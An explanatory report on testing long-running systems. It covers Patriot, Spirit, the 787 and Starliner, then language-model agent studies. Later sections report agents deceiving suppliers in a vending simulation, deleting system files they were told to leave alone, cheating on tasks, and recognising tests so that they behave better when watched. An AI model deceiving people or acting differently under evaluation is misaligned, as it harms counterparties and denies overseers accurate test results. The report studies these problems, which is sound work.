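The computer's clock counted tenths of a second since start-up as a whole number, and the software converted this count into seconds. A tenth has no exact binary form, and the registers held only 24 bits, so the converted time was slightly short. The error grew by about a ten-millionth of a second with each tick. It reached 0.0034 seconds after an hour and 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks. By GAO's figures, the 100-hour error moved the range gate 687 metres.

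The Patriot system stopped tracking a Scud after about 20 hours of running, when its range gate had shifted by 50 percent. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The shift grew with the target's speed as well as with running time. The designers had expected the Patriot to face Soviet aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to run for only a few hours before moving to another site. After four hours, the error for an aircraft at that speed would be about nine metres. In Saudi Arabia, the Army left batteries running in fixed positions against missiles that flew at about 3,750 miles per hour.

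GAO did not describe the prewar tests, but a four-hour test would not have exposed the fault even with a simulated Scud, because the range gate would have shifted by about 10 percent and the battery would still have tracked its target. Testers would have had a warning only if they had measured the shift as well as whether the battery tracked the target.

Israeli crews did collect such measurements, but American commanders had decided against using data recorders for fear that they might shut the system down. The Israeli data reached the Patriot Project Office in Alabama on 11 February and showed a 20 percent shift after eight hours. The office released a software correction on 16 February but did not calculate how long a battery could run safely without it. On 21 February, it warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran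 the day after the attack.

Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock and removed the error. A one-day test ending with a simulated Scud would have revealed the fault, as would a quicker test that set the clock to 100 hours and simulated a single interception. An engineer could also have calculated the rounding error by hand. The project office ran an endurance test only after the failure.

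### The Spirit rover

Spirit landed on Mars on 4 January 2004 and stopped communicating normally on 21 January, its 18th Martian day, or sol. Reeves and Neilson explain the failure in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*. They had led the rover's flight software and fault protection teams, so they were partly examining their own work.

Spirit stored its data in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. A commercial software library managed the files and kept a map of them in the computer's working memory. When the rover deleted a file, the library freed the space in flash but kept the file's entry in the map. The size of the map therefore depended on the largest number of files each folder had ever held.

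The map started with 256 kilobytes of memory. Whenever it filled up, the library took another 256 kilobytes from the rover's free memory, which was normally a little over four megabytes. The developers could have limited this growth but had not. Because of another incorrect setting, when the memory ran out, the software suspended whichever task had asked for more instead of reporting an error.

On sol 18, the rover created many files while checking a mirror mechanism. It ran out of memory, and the software suspended the task that was writing the files. A monitoring program detected the suspended task and restarted the computer, as its designers had intended. Restarting cleared the working memory, but the computer rebuilt its map of the files from the folders in flash, including the entries for deleted files. The next attempt to create a file used up the memory again and caused another restart.

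The suspended task also held a lock on the file system. The shutdown procedure needed this lock and had no limit on how long it would wait, so Spirit could not switch itself off at night. Its batteries drained until a separate circuit cut the power. On sol 21, the team regained control with a command that made the computer use a small, empty file system in working memory instead of the one in flash memory. Reeves and Neilson think that NASA might well have lost the mission without this command, which dated from an earlier Mars project. Spirit resumed normal science on sol 33.

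Before launch, Spirit's team tested individual units and the complete system, used hardware-in-the-loop test beds, and rehearsed surface operations. But the rehearsals produced fewer and less varied files than the real mission. The test beds also started with fewer files than Spirit had when it landed, because Spirit still had files from the software it had used at launch and the team had not reproduced every manoeuvre and communication session of the flight to Mars.

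A test much shorter than 11 sols could probably have exposed the fault. The memory the map needed depended on the number of files, so testers could have filled a test bed with as many files as the rover might accumulate and then restarted it. Reeves and Neilson doubt that anything except a rehearsal of more than 11 sols would have exposed the fault, and they considered such a test impractical on the project's schedule.

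In one rehearsal, the team had recorded the free memory falling, but nobody analysed the readings until after the failure on Mars. Some of the software developers knew that the map could keep growing and had planned to study its memory use before choosing the final settings. They never finished the study because the tests produced no errors and other work seemed more urgent.

### The Boeing 787's generator controllers

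In an airworthiness directive in the Federal Register (2015), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power after 248 days of continuous operation. The 787 has four main generator control units, which manage the generators on its engines. Each contains a software counter that overflows after 248 days, putting the unit into a failsafe mode. If all four units had started at the same time, they would all enter this mode together, regardless of the phase of flight. The FAA judged that the crew could then lose control of the aircraft.

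A counter overflows when it reaches the largest number it can hold. The directive does not give the size or units of this one, but the figure of 248 days suggests a common design. A signed 32-bit counter can hold numbers up to 2³¹ − 1. If it counts hundredths of a second, it overflows after

2³¹/100 = 21,474,836 seconds ≈ 248.55 days

Having four controllers protects an aircraft if one fails at random, but not against this fault, because all four run the same software and can reach the limit at the same instant. A planetary base with this fault would reach the limit just before the halfway point of a 500-day mission, however many identical controllers it had.

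Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing, and the FAA's directive contains no report of a 787 losing power this way in flight. The FAA still skipped the usual public comment period before issuing the rule. The rule required airlines to switch off the electrical power at least every 120 days, which the FAA estimated would take one hour of work and cost $85. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required airlines to install new software as the permanent fix.

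The FAA did not explain how Boeing's laboratory found the overflow. To find such a fault by waiting, testers would have to run the controllers for more than eight months. If the test software let them set the counter, they could start it a few minutes below its maximum and see the result the same day. A programmer could also find the fault without testing by comparing the counter's range with the longest time the unit might run.

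### The Starliner test flight

Boeing built Starliner to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Its first flight, on 20 December 2019, had no crew. The capsule timed its manoeuvres with a mission clock, which it should have set from its Atlas V rocket during the last part of the countdown. NASA explained that a coding error made the capsule set the clock too early, nearly 11 hours before launch.

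The rocket worked normally and released the Starliner capsule, which should have fired its engines about half an hour after lift-off to enter a stable orbit. The capsule's clock was hours ahead, already past the time set for the manoeuvre, so it did not fire them. Controllers in Houston sent commands for the manoeuvre, but problems with the radio link delayed them. By then the capsule had used too much fuel to dock with the station, and it landed in New Mexico two days later.

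Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* reported that Boeing and United Launch Alliance, which built the rocket, missed the error because their joint launch simulation stopped when the capsule separated. John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager, said that running it "a number of minutes longer" would have exposed the problem. A complete simulation from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, and the team had thought it more logical to test the mission in pieces.

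Splitting a test this way can hide an error even if the pieces cover every minute of the mission. The launch test passes because the capsule does not use the clock until later. The orbital test also passes if the testers start it with the correct time. The error appears only if they start the orbital test with the clock setting that the launch test produced.

Because of the timer problem, Boeing reviewed the rest of the software during the flight and found another defect. Before re-entering the atmosphere, Starliner discards its service module, which carries many of its thrusters. The module's controller needed one map of the thrusters while attached to the capsule and another after separation, but it had only the first. The discarded module might have struck the capsule and damaged its heat shield. SpaceNews reported that engineers sent corrected software about three hours before landing.

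Boeing had tested this software too, but with a stand-in for the real controller, which was in New Mexico for an engine test. The stand-in also had the wrong thruster map, so even a longer simulation with it would have missed the error. Finding the error required the real controller or a more accurate stand-in.

In NASA's *Boeing's Starliner Makes Progress Ahead of Flight Test with Astronauts*, investigators concluded that tests had missed both defects "despite their detectability" and that people on the ground had prevented the loss of the spacecraft in both cases. Of the final review's 80 recommendations, 21 concerned testing and simulation, including one for an end-to-end test before every flight, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020). Kathy Lueders, who led human spaceflight at NASA, told SpaceNews that the problems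 had been "across interfaces".

### Which tests find which failures

Short tests can miss failures for different reasons. The Patriot's error grew with the time since start-up, while Spirit's depended on how many files its folders had held. Starliner's appeared when the mission passed from one phase to the next. Testers who know which condition matters can often create it directly instead of waiting for it.

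The table sorts the failures in these cases, and some from earlier tests, by how they develop.

| Type of failure | Example | Would more short runs find it? | Would a long run find it? | Quicker method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation: something builds up until it fills the available space | Spirit's file entries | No, if each run starts clean | Yes, with realistic activity | Start nearly full, or track the trend in memory and storage |
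| Drift: an error grows with time | Patriot's clock | Only if testers measure the error | Yes, after about 20 hours | Set the clock forward, or calculate the error |
| Overflow: a counter exceeds its largest value | Boeing 787 generator controllers | No | Yes, after 248 days | Start the counter near its limit, or check its range |
| Wear: equipment deteriorates | Pumps and membranes in the Houston water tests | No, if the equipment is new each time | Yes, on real equipment | Age the parts with heat or repeated use, with some loss of realism |
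| Rare coincidence: harmless events combine | A stuck sensor during a fan failure | Yes, with enough varied runs | Yes, with enough hours | Fault injection, or a search for likely combinations |
| Faulty recovery: the response to a fault causes more trouble | CASE's restart weakness, Spirit's repeated resets | Only if a fault occurs in a realistic state | Only if a fault occurs | Inject faults late in a simulated mission |
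| Hand-over: one phase passes bad information to the next | Starliner's clock | No, if each run covers one phase | Yes, if it crosses the boundary | Start each phase from the state the previous one produced |

The quicker methods work best for drift and overflow, because a few lines of arithmetic can predict these failures. They are weakest for wear, because simulator builders need data from real pumps to know how fast a simulated pump should deteriorate. Engineers can age real parts quickly by running them hotter or more often, but this may miss damage that depends on time alone.

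Many short runs find coincidences that could happen at any moment, but they may miss one that matters only after the system has changed. An article copied to the Information Security News mailing list describes a possible example from Spirit. According to the article, on sol 15 the team sent the rover a program to delete its old folders, but only one of the program's two parts arrived. The team scheduled the other part for sol 19, but the rover was already failing by then. Reeves and Neilson do not mention this, so the story needs some caution. If it is accurate, the lost transmission did harm only because the rover had spent months accumulating files. The same loss would have had no effect in a simulation that started with empty folders, however many times the testers ran the simulation.

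Spirit's failure also involved more than one row of the table. Accumulated files used up the memory, and faulty recovery then turned one restart into a repeating cycle. A test for either problem alone might have missed the combination. For example, a tester who restarted a rover with few files would have seen it recover.

Speeding up a simulation can also hide faults that depend on how long the computer has been running. At its 2003 speed, the life-support simulator BioSim would simulate 500 days in one minute. A fault that depended on the number of simulated days could appear in that time if the agent kept up, but a counter measuring how long the agent's own computer had been running would advance by only a minute. Testers need to know which clock each part of the software uses, or they may record 500 days of testing for a component that has run for only one minute.

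Setting a clock forward has a similar limitation, because it changes the date but leaves the memory, files and sensors as they were on the first day. It would have easily exposed the Patriot's error but not Spirit's.

### Software ageing and planned restarts

Computer scientists call the gradual decline of a long-running program software ageing. Memory leaks, rounding errors, leftover files and other small effects build up, although the code itself does not change. The usual remedy, software rejuvenation, is to restart the program on a schedule, before it fails. The FAA's 120-day rule for the 787 worked this way, and airlines could apply it at once, more than three years before the FAA required the new software.

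Restarting too often can be worse than restarting too seldom, because each restart carries some risk. A simple model shows the balance. Suppose the failure rate rises in proportion to the time since the last restart, so that after t hours it is ct failures per hour, and each restart has a probability p of going wrong. If operators restart the system every τ hours during a mission of T hours, the expected number of failures is approximately

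T(cτ/2 + p/τ)

The first term is the risk from ageing, and the second is the risk from restarting. The total is lowest when

τ = √(2p/c)

Suppose, to use invented figures, that an agent's failure rate reaches one in 10,000 hours after 100 days without a restart, and that one restart in 1,000 goes wrong. Restarting about every nine days then minimizes expected failures. Over a 500-day mission, the expected number of failures is 3.0 with no restarts, 0.5 with daily restarts and 0.11 with a restart every nine days. For a real system, the chance of a restart going wrong would have to come from tests of restarting in the middle of realistic work. CASE's developers had not yet passed such tests in 2018.

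Another assumption in the model is that a restart removes everything that has built up. On Spirit, restarting cleared the working memory but left the cause of the fault in flash memory. If an agent on a base saves its state so it can resume work, it may save the error too. Developers therefore have to decide which information a restart should keep.

A restart can also erase information the system needs. After an unexpected reset, Spirit's computer no longer had a record of where its main antenna was pointing. When the rover next tried to use the antenna, the fault protection cancelled the communication session and changed the rate at which Spirit could receive commands. For a while, this made the reset harder to diagnose.

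The timing of restarts also matters. A Patriot battery could not defend anything for the 60 to 90 seconds it took to restart, although an accurate clock was worth that short gap. On the 787, switching off the whole aircraft resets the counters in all four controllers at once. This is safe as long as the airline repeats the procedure on time, but if it missed the next two, all four controllers would reach their limit at the same moment. A base could reduce this risk by restarting its backup controllers on different days, so that one stayed in control while another restarted.

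Spirit's team monitored the free memory and planned to stop all activities if it fell to 800 kilobytes. They also installed software that removed old file entries each time the computer started and switched to the empty file system automatically after several resets. They decided against the more thorough repair of limiting the map's memory. They did not know how the rest of the software would behave when the map reached its limit, and testing this would have taken too much of the rover's short expected life.

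### The limits of case reports

Investigations like these can prove that a kind of failure is possible, but they cannot show how common it is. An analyst estimating a failure rate from Dhahran would need to know how many Patriot batteries ran for more than 20 hours and how often a Scud then approached. GAO examined one failure and did not collect those figures. Failures that destroyed something or embarrassed someone are also more likely to enter the public record. If a developer finds an overflow during a routine review and fixes it before selling the product, outsiders may never hear about it.

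Precautions taken after a failure can also make later operation weaker evidence about the original system. Spirit's twin, Opportunity, landed just as the team was regaining control of Spirit, and the new precautions applied to both rovers. Opportunity's later success is therefore weak evidence of how often the original software would have failed.

A missing test also looks obvious once investigators know the cause of a failure, even if it was one of many that engineers could have run in the limited time before the flight. Mulholland made this argument about Starliner and denied that his team had taken shortcuts. Reeves and Neilson similarly describe a three-year development schedule in which the team could address only its most important problems.

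This defence is reasonable for failures that nobody had reason to expect, but weaker when someone already had data pointing to the problem. The Army had the Israeli measurements two weeks before the attack on Dhahran, and Spirit's team had recorded the shrinking memory in a rehearsal. Both groups could have learned more from earlier tests and operations. On a planetary base, setting limits in advance would help only if someone also had the job of checking the readings.

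Starliner's later history shows how limited the lessons of a single case can be. Boeing began running end-to-end rehearsals before the next flights, and Exterra JSC's *Software Milestone Achieved by Starliner Team* reported that the one for the first crewed flight lasted more than 100 hours. On that flight, in June 2024, the capsule lost thrusters as it approached the station and temporarily could not manoeuvre properly. Its two astronauts reached the station safely, but NASA later brought the capsule home without them. In February 2026, NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and released a report citing hardware failures, gaps in qualification testing, and poor leadership and culture as causes.

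According to The Space Review, some thrusters had already failed on both uncrewed flights, and tests before the first had shown that they might get hotter than their qualification limits allowed. The longer software rehearsals were a sensible response to the faulty clock, but they could not show whether a real thruster would overheat.

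## Experiments on long runs by language-model agents

The Patriot battery and the Spirit rover ran code that programmers had written and engineers could later read to find the fault. An agent built on a language model is harder to examine, because nobody writes out its actions in advance. Researchers learn how it behaves over a long run mainly by running it.

A language model is a program that continues text. To make an agent, developers connect the model to other software, called a harness. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools, carries out the tool commands the model writes, and adds the results to the text the model reads at the next step. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) note in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, that the same model can complete longer tasks in a better harness. A test result therefore applies to the model and harness together.

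CASE's planner could choose only from procedures that people had written, whereas a language-model agent with access to a computer's command line can write commands that its designers didn't foresee. Designers can limit the agent to a few tools, such as one that opens and closes valves, but it still chooses which valve to open and when. The language model in ASTREA, the controller on the space station, only gave occasional advice, while the agents in the experiments below choose every action.

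The agent's own output also becomes part of its input. If it writes on the third day that a half-empty tank is full, it will read that statement again at later steps and may base its plans on it. This differs from CASE's restart problem, which happened because CASE lost its history.

### The per-step model

In the simplest model of a long run, each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, so the chance of n steps without an error is pⁿ.

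Suppose an agent on a base makes one decision a minute and gets each one right with probability 0.999. A four-hour run contains 240 decisions, so the chance of a faultless run is 0.999²⁴⁰, or about 79 percent. In 91 days, the length of the 1997 habitat test in Houston, the agent would make 131,040 decisions, and its chance of getting them all right is about 10⁻⁵⁷. For a 99 percent chance of 500 faultless days, its error rate could be no higher than about one in 72 million decisions.

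This is the earlier calculation for a constant failure rate, with decisions in place of hours. It is too pessimistic in treating every error as fatal, because agents can correct some of their errors and many of the rest do no harm. The table shows the possible effect if the agent corrected 99 percent of its errors and only one in 100 of the rest were dangerous.

| Chance of avoiding | Four hours | 91 days | 500 days |
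|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 79% | almost zero | almost zero |
| Any uncorrected error | 99.8% | 27% | 0.07% |
| Any dangerous uncorrected error | 99.998% | 98.7% | 93% |

The same agent can therefore look very unsafe or fairly safe depending on two figures, which are invented here and which testers would have to measure. At one error every 1,000 minutes, a four-hour run would contain an average of 0.24 errors, so it would be almost useless for measuring these figures. To show with 95 percent confidence that the agent corrects at least 99 percent of its errors, testers would need to see it correct about 300 in a row, which would take 208 days. Fault injection would be quicker. Testers could plant false statements in the agent's notes and see whether it finds them, although planted errors may be easier to spot than the agent's own.

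The model also assumes that errors are independent. If the agent made its errors in bursts of ten at the same average rate, a burst would start only once in 10,000 decisions. The chance of a faultless four-hour run would rise to about 98 percent, but the agent would have to deal with ten errors at once in each burst. A faultless short run would therefore be weaker evidence about this agent than about one whose errors were independent.

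Real failures do cluster, at least by task. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier test, τ-bench, in which the model GPT-4o completed 61 percent of a shop's customer-service tasks in a single attempt, but only 25 percent in all eight attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 2 percent. Evidently the model could do some tasks reliably and kept failing others.

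### How success falls as tasks get longer

The preprint *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested the per-step model directly. Mittal gave nine language models four kinds of artificial task, each with an exactly known number of steps. In three of them, the agent had to keep account balances up to date, track a changing variable or make a series of edits to a text. In the fourth, it had to follow a hidden chain by looking up each link with a tool, so it could not plan the route in advance. A program checked the answers, so no human or other model had to judge them.

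Across 10,664 runs, the pⁿ formula fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. The hidden chain was the hardest task. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, succeeded every time at two and four steps, 87 percent of the time at eight and 13 percent at 16, so a test that stopped at four steps would not have shown the decline. From the result at eight steps, the formula predicts about 75 percent at 16, so this is one of the cases where performance dropped much faster than predicted.

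The success rates in the hidden-chain task are probably imprecise. They are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs for each model and length, and two successes in 15 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 38 percent. The models were also small or old by late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Mittal gives an average success rate of 0.61 per step and projects 42 percent success over eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2 percent, so this headline calculation is wrong as stated.

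Khanal and colleagues wrote 396 more realistic tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long they thought a person would need. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses. After removing duplicates, the team had 23,392 completed attempts. In the standard harness, used for about half of these, average success fell as follows.

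| Estimated time for a person | Average success |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% |

The averages reported by Khanal and colleagues do not support their claim that success declines faster than the per-step model predicts. They treat a task in the 30-to-120-minute group as equivalent to four short ones, so the per-step model predicts 34 percent success (0.763⁴), but the agents achieved 50.5 percent. Eight of the ten language models did better than their short-task scores would predict.

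The multiplier of four is doubtful in any case, because human time is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes can require only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length require 15 to 25. This may explain why scores fell more on longer tasks for software than for documents. When Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for unfinished tasks, the average software score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the average document score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

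Completion rates also varied widely between models. The best three completed 80 to 83 percent of the longest tasks, while the smallest completed 8 percent. The study did not include the leading closed models, which its researchers expected to be more reliable. Even the longest tasks were short by the standards of a base. The paper gives the step limit as 50 in one place and 70 in another, and an agent making one decision a minute would reach the higher limit in 70 minutes.

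Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tried to separate the length of a task from an agent's inefficiency. Their benchmark, HORIZON, measures length by the smallest number of actions a perfect agent would need, so a simple task doesn't count as long just because an agent keeps failing and takes 50 steps. For example, finding and buying headphones for under $200 on a website takes eight actions. They made tasks longer by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one.

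The experiments covered over 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot, using versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. As tasks got longer, success held up or declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply, whereas the per-step model predicts the largest losses at the start. The length at which success dropped varied between settings. The robot might move one coloured block reliably but fail completely when a task needed three moves in a row.

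A sharp drop in performance is worse than a steady decline for someone testing a planetary base, because good results on short tasks give little indication of where the drop will come. But combining tasks can make them harder as well as longer, since the agent has to keep one job from disturbing another, and HORIZON cannot fully separate the effects of length and difficulty.

### Errors that stay in the history

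An agent's ability to recover from errors matters even more than how often it makes them, and the evidence on recovery is discouraging. In Mittal's longer runs, agents got 58 percent of steps right in the first third of a run and 44 percent in the last third. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered. The drop in accuracy does not prove that agents made new errors more often as they went on, because in the account-keeping task one wrong balance makes later balances wrong even if the agent does the remaining arithmetic correctly.

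Khanal and colleagues found that some agents failed earlier in longer tasks. The model GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first part in 1 percent of attempts at the shortest tasks and 25 percent of attempts at the longest. They attribute this to agents persisting with a wrong idea. A simpler possibility is that the first part of a long task is harder than the first part of a short one.

Clearing out the history can make the problem worse. Mittal compared agents that could read everything so far with agents that received only a summary of the current state and the most recent messages. Success fell more steeply with length for the second group. When an agent received all the steps in a single message, success fell at about the same rate as in the ordinary back-and-forth. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, rather than the amount of text, causes the decline. This is plausible, but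 cutting the history also removes information the agent may need, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

In the second harness of Khanal and colleagues, agents could save observations to a notepad that was shown to them at every step. None of the ten models did better on the longer tasks with the notepad, and the researchers judged that six did worse. They think writing and rereading notes used up the agents' limited steps and reading capacity. Over 91 days, the full record would be too long to read at each step, so a harness would have to summarise or store something, and its method for doing so would need testing as carefully as the model.

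The same study tried to detect "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress. The best models appeared to melt down most often, with DeepSeek V3 doing so in 19 percent of attempts at the longest tasks. This result probably comes from how the detector works. It measures the variety of tools used in five calls at a time, and the chosen threshold is reached when at least four of the five use different tools. A capable agent doing complicated work could easily trigger it, while an agent stuck repeating one command would not. Engineers who wanted an alarm like this on a base would need to check it against runs in which they knew what had gone wrong.

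Some errors can be recognized only much later. Wang and colleagues sorted HORIZON's failures into seven types and found that planning errors and forgotten instructions became dominant as tasks grew longer. In one example, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments part of a database, and during a later clean-up the agent proposes deleting an index there. In another, an agent is told early on to leave system files alone and later deletes one. In both cases the instruction was still in the text the model could read.

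Conventional software seldom fails in this way as a run gets longer. An engineer could have calculated when the Patriot's clock error would matter, but there is no such calculation for when an agent will stop following a rule it was given on the first day. Testers could check whether an agent still follows a safety rule by giving it the rule at the start and creating a reason to break it after several weeks of work.

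In HORIZON, a language model sorted the failed runs into categories, so the proportions are less certain than the examples. On 40 failed runs, the model's agreement with one person's labels was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two human experts agreed with each other less, at 0.61, which suggests that the categories leave room for judgement.

### Simulations that last a year

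A few tests cover much longer periods of simulated time. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine business, which involves ordering stock, setting prices and paying fees. None of these tasks is difficult on a given day, so the test mainly shows whether an agent can keep handling them consistently over time.

The shortest run by the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted about 18 simulated days. The model treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, and then could not stock the machine. It searched for a support team that did not exist, sent emails about a system failure, and declared the business closed. When the daily fees continued, it sent an emergency message about unauthorised charges. The original mistake was small, and waiting a day or so might have solved it. In its best run, the same model managed the business well, so a tester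 who saw only one run could have judged it either capable or incapable of the job.

The current version is *Vending-Bench 2* by Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in simulated and real businesses. Each agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries may come late, and customers may demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 was then second with $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three newer models later that month, of which GPT-6 Sol did best, with $14,428 over six runs.

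These results are strong evidence against the harshest form of the per-step model. A one-year run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If each message had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal error, an agent would get through 4,500 messages only about 1 percent of the time. The best agents must be making far fewer errors than that or, more likely, recovering from most of them.

A simulated year is less impressive as a test of endurance, though, because an agent on a base making one decision a minute would make 3,000 to 6,000 decisions in two to four days. Five runs are also very few. Even if none of a model's five runs ended in bankruptcy, its true bankruptcy rate could be as high as 45 percent at 95 percent confidence. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page also lists the scores, but they come from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so they are not an independent check.

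An agent can also score well while behaving badly. According to Andon Labs, all three of the newer models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote itself a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Under the instructions, only the final bank balance counts, so none of this lowers the score. An agent on a base could keep the oxygen tanks full while giving the crew false information, and testers would notice only if their pass criteria included honest reporting.

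A test of a language-model agent should also include a conventional rule-based program for comparison, since the program might do better. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a simulated network of vending machines that share a warehouse, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a rule-based stock controller. Fixed rules suit narrow problems like this one, and many jobs on a base are also narrow, such as keeping carbon dioxide within limits.

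### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI performance on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that METR scores the difficulty of each task by how long people take to complete it, then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a chosen rate, usually 50 or 80 percent.

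A 50 percent horizon of 40 hours means that the model completes about half the tasks that would take a person 40 hours. The model may finish in much less time, and it starts each task afresh. Harmless and destructive failures also count the same. The horizon therefore does not measure how long an agent can run safely.

The latest reported time horizon is about one working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, attributes this figure to The Information, which reported it for recent models including GPT-6 Astra. The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The figure is best treated as approximate because this is a second-hand account of METR's results.

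A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. If a model had a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, a working week, and the per-step model held, its 80 percent horizon would be about 13 hours and its 99 percent horizon about 35 minutes. These figures are illustrations, not METR's measurements, and real agents may lose reliability faster or more slowly. But a life-support system would need a success rate far above 80 percent, and the horizon at that rate could be very short even for a model with a long 50 percent horizon.

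METR has also had trouble finding tasks long enough to challenge the best models. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America. The lengths of the new tasks are estimates, so horizons that depend on them are less certain than those based on timed human work.

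The update also included tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them. In one, they had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. An agent on a base would also need judgement at times, because it would have to decide whether a strange reading means a leak or a faulty sensor without a correct answer to check against.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's tasks favour clear-cut problems because a computer has to be able to mark them. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, which he reads as showing much shorter horizons on real research work. He writes that the horizon at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly inside OpenAI between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Both kinds of data could be accurate, since they measure different work.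 Data from real work would be the better guide for a base if that work were similar to the base's.

### Models that recognise a test

All these experiments rely on the assumption that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Conventional software can't distinguish the two unless someone programs it to. A language model may recognize a test because its training data included a description of it or because its surroundings look artificial. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

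In Vending-Bench 2, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation and recalled details of the paper describing it, according to a post by Andon Labs relayed by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model treated a supplier going out of business as a trap and customer complaints as test questions. It placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and ranked 12th. Other weaknesses might account for the poor result, but the model's suspicion is a concern in itself, because an agent on a base could respond wrongly to a real leak if it mistook the leak for a drill.

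Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task they could cheat on, with and without a line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, this comparison used one environment, and peralice called the findings tentative.

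Developers have begun to measure evaluation awareness from signs inside the model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses figures that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. The analysis behind them linked internal signs of awareness to a specific choice in 43 percent of the model's test transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, outsiders cannot correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

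A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose an agent fails a fraction q of real runs. In tests, it recognises the simulation a fraction a of the time and then never fails. Testers will see it fail in only

(1 − a)q

of the test runs. A thousand clean runs would normally put the 95 percent limit on q at 0.3 percent, as before. If the agent recognised 80 percent of the tests, the limit would be five times as high, at 1.5 percent. If it recognised all of them, the thousand runs would give no limit at all, and neither would a million. Testers cannot solve this by running the simulation longer, because a longer run gives the agent more opportunities to notice something artificial.

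An agent might easily recognise that a base is simulated, for example because its fault detectors are perfect, as most of HabSim's are. Testers can make the simulation more realistic, or compare runs with and without an explicit statement that the run is a test, as peralice did. If the agent behaves the same with and without the statement, that is mildly reassuring, though the agent may have recognised the test in both cases.

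Ordinary work inside a company gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI reported problems that had appeared when it used a long-running model internally. Such reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for. However, they are little help in estimating a failure rate, as was true of the investigations of Patriot and Spirit.

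## What changes when real people are present

If a language-model agent mistakes a leak for a drill in a simulation, the testers learn something and start again. On an occupied base the same mistake could kill someone, so how severe a failure is and how much time it leaves to respond matter as much as how often it happens. People also do things the simulator's builders did not include, such as sleeping through an alarm. But they notice and repair faults, and a base with an alert crew may be safer than one run by automation alone.

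A rough formula keeps these effects apart. Suppose n faults occur during a mission that would each be disastrous if nobody dealt with them. If the crew and the automation together fail to deal with a fraction m of them in time, and the crew's own errors cause h disasters on average, the expected number of disasters is

nm + h

A run with no people in it, like CASE's, can help estimate n and the automation's share of m, but it gives no information about h.

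### If carbon dioxide removal stops

The time a crew has to respond depends mostly on the size of the room. Doctors and engineers measure carbon dioxide by its partial pressure, the part of the total air pressure that the gas contributes, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Air at sea level has a total pressure of 760 mmHg, so 7.6 mmHg is 1 percent. The estimate below makes these assumptions:

- Six people each breathe out 1.04 kilograms of carbon dioxide a day. NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2022) gives this figure for a day that includes exercise.
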